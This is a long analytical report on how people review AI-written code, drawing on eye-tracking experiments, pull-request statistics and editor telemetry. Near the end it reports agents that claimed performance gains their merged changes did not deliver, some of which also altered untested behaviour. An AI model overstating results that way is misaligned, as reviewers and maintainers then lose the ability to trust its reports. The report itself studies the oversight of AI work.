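When people read code, their eyes pause on one spot and then jump quickly to another. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the eye tracker sat at the lower edge of the screen and took 60 readings a second. The researchers counted a pause of more than 200 milliseconds, or about 12 readings, as a fixation. Software matched each reading to a position in the file. The researchers marked areas of interest, such as a single function, and added up the fixation time within each.

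People take in most of what they see during fixations and very little during saccades, so a fixation on a line is good evidence that the person saw it. It is weaker evidence of how they interpreted the line, because a long fixation can reflect either interest or difficulty. Eye tracking also can't show whether a reviewer noticed that something was missing, such as the invoice function's ownership check.

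Eye tracking is more conclusive when it shows that someone didn't look. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers while they programmed with an AI tool that suggested code. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions, and looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds on average. This doesn't mean they accepted code unread, because people can ignore a suggestion they don't want. But counting the suggestions displayed would greatly overstate how many the developers considered.

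### Human-written code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code in their experiment. They took it from two open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to rule out AI-generated code. They shortened it to four Python files of about 77 lines each and planted faults in them. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, had up to ten minutes to review each file.

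The researchers asked participants to imagine a company that let its staff use a fictional internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled any code it wrote. The labels covered seven segments of two to 25 lines. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files. To compare how people read identical code with and without a label, the researchers rotated the labels so that half of the participants saw each segment labelled and half saw it unlabelled.

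A label gave the chatbot's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole segment. One labelled function converted Celsius to Kelvin, as its prompt requested, but the description inside the function referred to Fahrenheit.

Participants fixated on code labelled as AI-generated for an estimated 39% longer (95% interval 9% to 75%). The researchers' statistical model gave this effect as 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (interval 0.09 to 0.56). Participants spent about five extra seconds on six lines with nested conditions, which normally took 15 seconds (33% more), and 15 extra seconds on a 25-line segment (60% more). The label made little difference for very short segments.

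One game developer's comment may explain why complex code might attract more attention when labelled as AI-written. The developer would assume that a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would immediately find the same complexity odd in an AI-written function.

The 60% figure is the largest of seven estimates, all with wide intervals, so chance may have inflated it. Khojah and colleagues worry that the extra time will be greater for the large changes that AI systems now submit. This is plausible, but they tested no code longer than 25 lines.

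Saccades, the eye's jumps between points of focus, were about the same length with or without the AI label, averaging between 85 and 110 pixels. The label's estimated effect was 0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.10), so a change of much more than 10% in either direction is unlikely. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

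### What the reviewers said

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. One soon decided that "it's all code" and needed careful review either way. The other 12 said they had applied different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to check labelled code for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. Many participants said they read labelled code more thoroughly.

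Khojah and colleagues see a gap between what people intended and what they did, but the evidence for it is mixed. One test manager, who trusted AI-written code more than human-written code, said they paid it little attention unless they had time to spare, yet they spent longer on the AI-labelled segments. However, the 39% is an average across all participants, and the researchers give no separate estimate for the 20 who reported no change in their approach. Those 20 may also have been right, since a person can apply the same standards to two pieces of code and take longer over one.

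In 2019, Ford and colleagues tracked programmers' eyes during reviews of GitHub pull requests. The programmers looked at social signals more than they remembered doing, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Beyond the Code Itself* (2021).

The researchers included the prompt mainly to make the label realistic, but 14 participants said they used it in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, looking back and forth between the two. Seven treated it as documentation and typically read it first to learn what the code was for, then moved on to the code. The other two did both. One reviewer asked the supposed author whether a discrepancy between the prompt and the code was intentional, and another criticised the prompt as unclear.

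### What the extra time could mean

Khojah and colleagues attribute the difference in behaviour solely to what participants believed about the code's origin. Their design doesn't fully support this, because the labelled code also came with a description and highlighting that drew reviewers' eyes to it. Someone who checks code against a description will probably look at it for longer, whoever wrote it. To isolate the effect of the belief, the researchers could have highlighted the unlabelled segments too, and attributed each one to a named colleague with a similar description of the task.

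Their conclusion about thoroughness is weaker still. Saccade length measures the distance between fixations, not how often a reader rereads the same code. A reviewer who reads 25 lines twice makes saccades of about the same length as one who reads them once, but spends about twice as long fixating in total. Most people would call the second reading extra scrutiny. Researchers also disagree about what short saccades mean. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) predicted that they would accompany low trust and a more random, less efficient search.

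The extra time also doesn't show that participants found more faults, because the researchers didn't measure how many they found. It may have helped participants notice mistakes, or they may have spent it rereading correct code.

Other studies help only a little. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chandrika and colleagues (2017) in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs, but people may look longer at a bug because they have already spotted it. When Dissanayake and colleagues combined gaze with scored repairs, as described earlier, gaze didn't reliably indicate success.

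*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of label and did measure accuracy. In the experiment, 37 students reviewed six changes to a Java program, each randomly labelled as high or low priority. They fixated on high-priority changes for an average of 271 seconds and on low-priority ones for 236 seconds. They judged 70% of the high-priority changes correctly and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With about 111 reviews for each label, the results are consistent with anything from a five-percentage-point drop in accuracy on high-priority changes to a 19-point gain. The paper also contains stray passages about an unrelated experiment with GitHub Copilot, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

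### Earlier experiments with machine labels

Bertram and colleagues had already found that labelling code as machine-generated could change where people looked without changing how long they took. They asked ten students to review six bug fixes in the same Java program that Yabesi and colleagues used. For each student, they randomly attributed three fixes to a human developer and three to an automated repair tool. Students looked more at the affected code when the fix was attributed to a human, and more at the tests when it was attributed to the tool.

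| Average per review | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Judged correctly | 65% | 60% |
| Time spent | 348 s | 350 s |
| Saccade length | 102 pixels | 104 pixels |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, but with only 30 reviews for each label, the study couldn't rule out large effects on accuracy. The five-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points.

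The evidence for the shift towards tests isn't strong either. The paper reports a significant overall change in the distribution of gaze, but its test statistic (F = 2.149 with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.2, above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The degrees of freedom may be a misprint, though, and a separate test of how much students looked at the affected code was significant. Khojah and colleagues couldn't have seen such a shift, because they gave participants no tests to look at.

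Huang, who also worked on that study, led a larger one, *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020). In it, 37 students lay in a brain scanner and judged 60 short pull requests, with 25 seconds for each. A picture identified the supposed author as a man, a woman or a machine, but people had written all the code. Different students saw the same pull request with different pictures.

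The students accepted 78.0% of pull requests labelled as machine-written, 79.7% of those attributed to men and 84.4% of those attributed to women. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept machine-written code. The three rates differ significantly as a group, but largely because the rate for women is higher. If each label received about a third of the 1,722 decisions, the 1.7-point gap between men and machines has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 6 points, so the experiment doesn't establish a bias against machines compared with men.

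Students did express such a bias afterwards. Their answers included 23 remarks that the machine-labelled changes were worse and eight that they were better. Only four students said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a pull request.

The brain scans don't show how reviewers respond to machine labels. Functional magnetic resonance imaging estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, and researchers interpret it by comparing two conditions. Huang and colleagues report scan results only for comparisons between code attributed to women and code attributed to men, which they used to predict the reviewer's gender. They obtained usable eye-tracking data from 24 of the 37 students and found no significant effect of the author label on overall measures such as fixation count or saccade length.

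### Repairing code that an AI did write

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people repaired code better when they knew its origin. They asked 28 people from a university community to repair three Java programs containing code by GitHub Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make 12 bugs. In a zoo management program, for example, it gave lions feathers. Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code.

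Participants who were told that an AI wrote the code repaired 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for those who weren't told (p = 0.04). They did better on eight bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. This is the most direct evidence here that telling people about an AI author can help them fix its mistakes, but the sample was small and included 12 people who had just finished an introductory Java course. The informed participants also used Copilot more during the repairs and reported a higher mental workload. The information may have helped by making them more careful or by encouraging them to ask Copilot for help.

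Differences in gaze explained little of the improvement. Informed participants spent more time looking at code relative to comments, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Across participants, this ratio accounted for about 1% of the variation in success. All the generated sections contained bugs, so the experiment couldn't test whether the information would also make people distrust correct code.

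### What the laboratory leaves out

Tang and colleagues didn't tell 14 of their participants that an AI system wrote the code, and 11 of those 14 said they hadn't realised it. Developers in 2026 may be quicker to suspect it, but the result suggests that the effect of a label depends partly on how often projects use one. Labels could also lose their effect as developers get used to them. Participants in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues saw a few labelled segments in an hour. If nearly every change a developer reviews has the same label, the developer can no longer use it to pick out code for extra attention.

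The participants also reviewed under unusual conditions. Each file was new and self-contained, so nobody had to trace how a change affected the rest of a program. Participants also couldn't run the code. One said they normally glance at AI-written code for obvious mistakes and otherwise rely on tests, but they couldn't use tests here. Others said they review changes by familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly, but the code in this experiment came from strangers.

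The participants worked in a quiet room with a researcher sitting nearby, facing away. They knew a device was recording their eyes, which may have made them read more carefully than usual, but nothing depended on how well they reviewed. At work, a developer with several other changes waiting might not spend an extra 15 seconds on a labelled function, or might spend far longer if a mistake could expose customers' invoices.

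## What pull request records show about review

Eye-tracking studies observe a few dozen people in a quiet room, whereas pull request records from GitHub and similar services let researchers study hundreds of thousands of real changes. These records show who opened a change, who commented on it or approved it, and when, but not whether anyone read the code.

### What one record contains

Suppose the online shop's agent opens a pull request for the invoice feature at 9:00, changing 200 lines. An AI reviewer comments two minutes later. At 9:30, the developer who assigned the task comments, telling the agent to fix a formatting error. Her colleague opens the diff at 14:30, reads for 20 minutes and approves the change without commenting. The developer merges it at 15:00.

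The pull request took six hours to merge. Its time to first review is two minutes if the AI reviewer counts, 30 minutes if any person's comment counts, and almost six hours if only a colleague's review counts. It received five human comments per thousand changed lines, or none if an instruction to the agent doesn't count as a review comment. The pull request record doesn't show the 20 minutes the colleague spent reading.

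| Indicator | Usual calculation | What it could reflect | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Changes with a recorded review ÷ all changes | Whether a team expects someone to look | Whether the reviewer read the code |
| Human share of reviews | Reviews by people ÷ all reviews | How much a team delegates to AI reviewers | Which reviews found faults |
| Comments per thousand lines | Comments ÷ changed lines × 1,000 | Close reading, or code that needs many corrections | Reading that led to no comment |
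| Time to first review | First review minus opening | How busy reviewers are | How long they read |
| Time to merge | Merge minus opening | Waiting, testing, revising and reviewing | Which of these took the time |
| Revert rate | Changes that undo earlier ones ÷ all changes | Faults that someone noticed after merging | Faults that nobody noticed |

Researchers have to choose which event to time a review from. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records at one software company, so they started timing at the first review or comment by a person other than the author. Timing from when a pull request is opened can also mislead. Some developers open one before the work is finished, so the wait for an approval can include time spent writing the code (*Who Approved This?*, 2026).

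### Who counts as a reviewer

Counting comments by AI systems as review can make agents' pull requests seem to get more review than people's. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. For their main comparison, they chose popular projects for which they had pull requests by both agents and people. In these projects, 71.08% of 9,616 agent-authored pull requests had at least one review comment, compared with 65.48% of 5,574 human-authored ones.

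AI agents were the only reviewers of 57.63% of the reviewed agent-authored pull requests and 52.93% of the reviewed human-authored ones. People took part in reviewing almost the same share of all pull requests in each group, about 30% of the agent-authored ones and 31% of the human-authored ones.

What people wrote was different. On agent-authored pull requests, 26% of human comments were commands to an AI agent, such as an instruction to fix a failed check. On human-authored ones, under 2% were. Dividing the study's comment totals by the number of pull requests gives three different comparisons:

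| Average comments per pull request | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Comments by people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comments by people, without commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agents' pull requests drew more discussion by the first count and much less by the last. Even the last count includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because the researchers couldn't reliably separate these from substantive feedback.

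The same problem may affect other studies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered received more comments on average than those written by people, and suggests that reviewers engaged with them more actively. Including automated comments in the data from Duma and colleagues would support the same conclusion, even though people commented less on the agents' pull requests.

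Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed. If a colleague read a change carefully and approved it silently, and neither the developer nor an AI reviewer commented, the study would count it as unreviewed. The researchers acknowledge this, and warn that they didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

The share of pull requests with no recorded review depended more on which projects were counted than on whether a human or an agent wrote the code. Across all the popular projects in the dataset, 61.38% of agent-authored pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 28.92% in the projects used for the comparison. In the remaining projects, the share must therefore have been about 74%. Comparing the 61.38% with a figure for human-authored code from other projects would show a large difference that may have little to do with agents.

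### Whether the agent is an author or a tool

A developer who asks an agent for a change and then checks the result can be counted as an independent reviewer or as an author rereading her own work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that this choice reverses the comparison between agents and people. They collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public GitHub projects that had changes by both agents and people, sorted the merged changes by who had taken part in the review, and averaged the shares across projects.

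| People in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as a tool, the person who ran it is the author, and only the bottom two rows are independent review. Those rows cover 25.4% of agent-authored changes and 48.0% of human-authored ones. If the agent counts as the author, review by the person who ran it is also independent, and the share for agent-authored changes rises to 65.5%.

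Both readings are valid, but they suit different purposes. A developer who inspects an agent's code may well catch a bug, but she is less likely to notice that she asked for the wrong thing, and nobody else learns how the code works. A colleague's review could help with both problems.

Agents' pull requests also received less discussion in these projects. No review comments were left on 50.2% of them, compared with 37.9% of human-authored ones. The difference remained after adjusting for the size of the change, as 27.8% of agent-authored pull requests had more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, compared with 34.5% of human-authored ones.

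### More reviews, but readier approval

In the projects studied by Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent-authored pull requests that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026. That was slightly below the share for human-authored pull requests, which held steady at 14%. These figures pool all pull requests, so they give busy projects more weight than the table above does. They also cover single months, while the table covers the whole period.

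*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) seems to show the opposite trend. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Their approval rate for human-authored changes in the same projects fell over that period, so they weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

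Both trends can be real, because a project can start requiring a review of every change while each reviewer approves more readily. The reviewers may have stopped looking closely, as people answering permission prompts seem to do. They may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, or had good experiences with its code. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, which is some evidence that the changes weren't getting easier, though size doesn't always reflect how hard a change is to check.

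These reviews took 3.5 times as long, even as comments declined. The study attributes the delay to changes waiting in longer queues, so the longer times don't necessarily indicate closer scrutiny.

### How a few heavy users move the average

Combined data can show a difference in review rates between AI-written and other code even when no project treats them differently. Suppose nine projects each have ten regular contributors, and a tenth has two, who run agents all day. Each of the nine larger projects reviews 80% of its changes, and the tenth reviews 50%, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

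| | AI-written changes | Other changes | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine projects | 20 | 100 | 80% of both |
| Tenth project | 120 | 10 | 50% of both |
| All ten combined | 300 | 910 | 68% of AI-written, 80% of other |

The combined figures show a gap of almost 12 percentage points because 40% of the AI-written changes came from two people in a project that reviews a smaller share of all its changes, AI-written or not. Averaging the ten projects' rates, with each project weighted by its number of contributors, puts both rates at about 79%.

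*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining developers on whether they understand their AI-assisted work. As background, the researchers analysed 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its opening.

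AI-written changes had a lower review rate than other changes in every month from October 2025 to June 2026 when all changes were pooled, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when review rates were averaged across projects, weighted by the number of core contributors. In June 2026, the pooled rates were 71.2% for AI-written changes and 78.8% for others, but the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. The weighted estimate for AI-written changes has a 95% interval of 73.4% to 82.1%, so a modest gap in either direction is still possible.

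The pooled figure is still useful for estimating how much AI-written code enters these projects without human review, because every unreviewed change counts toward that total. But it doesn't show that a typical team reviews AI-written code less often. Most of the gap seems to come from projects that merge unusually many changes per contributor.

The researchers excluded from this comparison 42 accounts they called "fleet operators", each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters they studied. In June 2026, people reviewed only 19.8% of these accounts' changes. Including them lowers the overall review rate that month from 77% to 68%, so about 40 accounts can make it look as though tens of thousands of contributors had become less careful about review. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may run conventional automation unrelated to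 AI.

### Fewer comments per line

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half in the same projects. In early 2024, before coding agents were common, people wrote 3.96 inline comments per thousand changed lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on changes without detected AI use and 1.44 on AI-written ones. Bodkin and colleagues see the drop as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

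Much of the decline in comments per line comes from changes getting larger. The average reviewed change had about 366 changed lines in early 2024. In June 2026, it had 603 without detected AI use and 772 with it. Multiplying the comment rates by these sizes gives about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024, compared with 1.10 without detected AI use and 1.11 with it in June 2026. Reviewers therefore wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, whether or not AI use was detected.

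Whether this amounts to less attention depends on what the extra lines contain. Files that a program generates automatically may need little reading, and the study didn't exclude them. New payment code needs as much reading as any other code, so a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much of it has probably read it less closely. The rate can also fall because the code has improved, or because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the minor problems.

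### When the number of changes doubles

He and colleagues studied what happened to reviewers at a company where output rose quickly. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI use may explain only part of this increase, because the researchers estimated, by comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, that AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

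The company was also growing, so its total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, and the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
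| With only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. People reviewed a smaller share of them, but the number they reviewed still more than doubled, and the number they commented on rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had limited capacity for detailed feedback and to have handled most of the extra pull requests by approving them.

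A careful reviewer may give a good change a silent approval because they have nothing to add, and half of the pull requests received one even before the mandate. But if reviewers had kept reading as closely as before, they would probably have commented on a similar share of the changes, unless the AI reviewers had already made the same points.

In a preliminary paper, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) also report that review slowed down. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, says the paper covers 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in the subject, but the economists did the analysis themselves. With AI, developers produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but the economists found no statistically significant increase in finished software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose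 from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports two of the paper's results inconsistently. Its opening summary gives 49% as the increase in comments per pull request, but the body gives 35% for comments and 49% for the time to review and merge. The body's figure for time must be right, since going from 7.03 to 10.48 days is a 49% increase.

Pull requests can take longer to merge without people spending longer reading them. In a steady queue, the average number of open pull requests equals the number opened per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. A team that opened five a day and kept each open for an average of 7.03 days would have about 35 open at once. With 23% more pull requests and an average of 10.48 days, it would have about 64. Each would then wait longer even if reviewers spent as many minutes on it as before. The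 increase in comments suggests that the pull requests also needed more discussion or correction, but the merge times alone aren't enough to establish that.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a similar finding from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics: teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time was 91% longer and the average pull request was 154% larger. This adds only weak support to the other two studies, because the figures are the vendor's own and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

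### What happens after approval

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality as human review declined. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

Merge rates and revert rates are weak evidence of how well people reviewed. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, a merge rate can be high because the work is good or because people approve almost anything. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. If the online shop's developers discovered the missing ownership check after merging, they might add it in a new pull request, which wouldn't count as a revert.

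Bug-fix pull requests could reveal some of these repairs. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests by the same estimate. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or finally fixing old bugs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. However, the researchers couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files, and a silent defect could take far longer than two weeks to surface.

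Running the merged code gives a more direct answer. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that agents had submitted to make software faster. In one, an agent claimed to have cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter test within three minutes, a second approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. By most indicators this was an active review, with two people, a useful comment and an approval, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

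The researchers ran 30 such merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the researchers' standard, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs its tests didn't cover. This was a small sample of an unusual kind of change, since a reader can't confirm a speed claim by reading the code. But it shows that even two attentive reviewers can approve a claim that nobody has checked.

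Review coverage has some connection with later problems. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that projects that often merged agents' code without review had the heaviest burden of maintaining it afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues report that McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found, before coding agents, that participation in review helped predict the number of defects after release. Review may prevent some of these problems, but projects that skip it may also test less, plan less and hurry more.

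### Why the studies disagree

Depending on the study and the definition, AI-written changes are reviewed slightly more than other changes, about equally often, or barely half as often.

| What counts as reviewed | AI-written | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Any comment, by a person or an AI system (Duma and colleagues) | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Any comment by a person (Duma and colleagues) | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Any human review, including the author's own (Agarwal and colleagues) | 65.5% | 69.5% |
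| Review by someone other than the author or the agent's user (Agarwal and colleagues) | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Formal review by another person, pooled, June 2026 (Bodkin and colleagues) | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| The same, weighted by contributors (Bodkin and colleagues) | 78.1% | 78.2% |

Some studies seem to disagree because they define review differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no outside reviews or comments. The study by Agarwal and colleagues reports 34.5% without human review, but that figure rises to 74.6% when it includes changes that only the agent's user had looked at. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-authored pull requests (22%) had review comments. The share reviewed may be higher, because an approval without comments is also a review.

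Other differences come from the projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied organisations that include large AI developers, where a colleague is usually available to review a change. Agarwal and colleagues included any project with at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and counted every project equally. Many of these projects probably have a single maintainer, with nobody else to review changes.

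Researchers also have trouble identifying AI-written code. Agents can leave configuration files, co-author lines, distinctive branch names and labels, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) document in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. But some tools leave no traces by default, and developers can erase others when they combine several commits into one. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, while the company studied by He and colleagues had labelled about 90% of its own pull requests as AI-written by April. That company may use AI more, but its internal labels could also cover much AI use that outsiders can't see.

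Missed AI use usually makes differences between AI-written and human-written changes look smaller. Suppose people review 80% of human-written changes and 70% of AI-written ones, but 40% of the changes classified as human-written are really AI-written. The review rate for the group classified as human-written is then 76%, so a true gap of ten points looks like six. Human-written changes can also be misclassified as AI-written. When a branch name starting with "claude/" was the only sign of AI use, Bodkin and colleagues could confirm it in 42% of the cases they sampled.

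Agents and people also do different work. In projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, and suggests they may be smaller and more focused. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-written changes were larger than others (a median of 66 lines against 41) and took longer to review, even after the researchers adjusted for size, author and month. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related changes took longer to review and drew more discussion than their other changes. A study whose agents mostly updated tests would therefore find quicker and lighter review than one whose agents changed login code,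 even if both had the same reviewers.

Some reading of code leaves no record, and no adjustment can recover it. A developer may read an agent's diff line by line in her editor before opening the pull request, or a colleague may read the change and discuss it with her in person. In both cases, the record can look the same as if nobody had checked the code. It is just as easy to overcount human review, because a person can leave a valid review by approving a change without opening a single file. An agent working through a person's account might also leave one.

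## Editor logs, session transcripts and who stands behind an approval

Pull request records leave out most of what happens between opening a change and approving it. Editor telemetry, the events that a program on the developer's computer records automatically, can show which files someone opened, how long a diff stayed in view, which suggestions they accepted, what they edited afterwards and whether they ran tests. A session transcript, the saved log of a conversation with a coding agent, adds what the user asked for and what the agent did. Researchers still have to infer whether someone read the code, because neither source records that directly.

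### From events to reading

*CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that runs inside Visual Studio Code and logs eight types of event: opening a file, leaving it, inserting code, deleting code, copying, pasting, switching to another program and switching back. Each entry includes the time in milliseconds and, where relevant, the text involved. To reduce noise, the tool ignores ordinary typing and logs an insertion only when the user accepts a suggestion of more than three characters or pastes code from outside the editor.

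The researchers tested the tool in 150 trials, in which two users performed known actions. They reported that it missed no events, but that about 13% of the switches between programs it logged were wrong. These results are good evidence that the log matches what happened in the editor, but they don't show what the users were thinking.

Suppose the colleague at the online shop checks the invoice change in her editor before approving it, and a somewhat fuller log records this:

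| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:30:00 | Opens the changed file |
| 14:32:10 | Switches to another program |
| 14:45:40 | Returns to the editor |
| 14:48:30 | Runs the tests |
| 14:50:00 | Closes the file |

The reviewer had the file open for 20 minutes, but her editor was in the foreground for only six and a half. She can't have read the file there for longer than that, and may have read it for much less. During the other thirteen and a half minutes, she may have been answering email or reading the same change on GitHub, where her editor can't log it.

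Other events are just as ambiguous.

| Logged event | Tempting conclusion | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the tests | She checked the change | The tests don't cover the fault |
| She accepts a suggestion | She judged it correct | She wanted to see it in place before judging it |
| She leaves accepted code unedited | The code was right | She never looked at it again |
| She stops typing | She is thinking about the code | She is waiting for the agent |

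As with permission prompts, very short decision times support firmer conclusions than long ones. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) treated a suggestion as unread if the developer rejected it within 0.3 seconds, a threshold chosen after pilot studies. Nine developers used the researchers' coding assistant in their ordinary work. When it offered code after every keystroke, they accepted 4.9% of suggestions and rejected 8.3% within 0.3 seconds. When it waited for a pause of roughly a second, they accepted 15.4% and rejected 1.1% within 0.3 seconds.

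The two phases ran one after the other, so something else may have changed between them. But the developers' standards probably didn't drop by two-thirds. An acceptance rate depends on when the tool offers code and how strictly people judge it. Al Awad and colleagues also warn that developers may accept code they intend to rewrite, and that the editor can lose events when the user switches to another program.

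Telemetry can also help establish who wrote a line, though not very reliably. Basha and colleagues compared three developers' finished code with the insertions in their logs. They labelled a line as AI-generated if it matched an insertion almost exactly, as AI-modified if it matched fairly closely, and otherwise as the developer's own. Against hand-assigned labels, the method had a precision of 77% but found only 41.5% of the lines it should have. The paper doesn't make clear which of the three labels these figures describe.

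### Accepting first and checking later

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) showed that programmers often accept code before they check it. The researchers gave 21 programmers a task of up to 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as people typed. Copilot logged each suggestion it displayed and whether the programmer accepted it. To find out what the programmers did between those events, the researchers had them watch a recording of their screen straight after the task and label each interval with one of 12 activities.

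Participants spent an average of 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code took 14%.

One of the 12 labels, "deferring thought", was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to check it later. Participants had practical reasons to do this. The editor showed suggestions in plain grey and coloured the code only after they accepted it. Copilot also tended to offer a function one line at a time, and the first line was hard to judge until the rest had arrived.

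Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before verifying them, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Checking time is usually measured from when a suggestion appears until the user accepts it. By that measure, participants spent an average of 3.25 seconds checking the suggestions they verified later, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when the later checking was included. Participants also did some further checking of suggestions they had verified before accepting, which raised the average for those from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

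Someone who accepts code quickly may therefore check it carefully afterwards or never check it at all. Participants verified the code immediately after 53% of deferred acceptances, and the study doesn't report how many of the rest they checked later.

These figures depend on participants' own labels, with only one label allowed per interval, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before. The practical lesson doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after, say, ten minutes, which would exclude code people accepted only to get a better look at it. But this measure wouldn't distinguish code that someone checked from code that nobody looked at again.

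### What a transcript adds

When developers use a coding agent, much of the activity moves from the editor into the conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Each transcript contains the user's requests, the agent's replies and the agent's actions, such as editing files and running commands. These developers may not be typical, because they had installed logging tools and their logs were public.

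*SWE-chat* (2026) analyses almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers. Users kept 59% of the agents' code in the versions they saved to their projects. In half of all turns, they corrected or interrupted the agent, or reported a failure. Anthropic's interruption rates for Claude Code are much lower, but they don't count corrections or failure reports.

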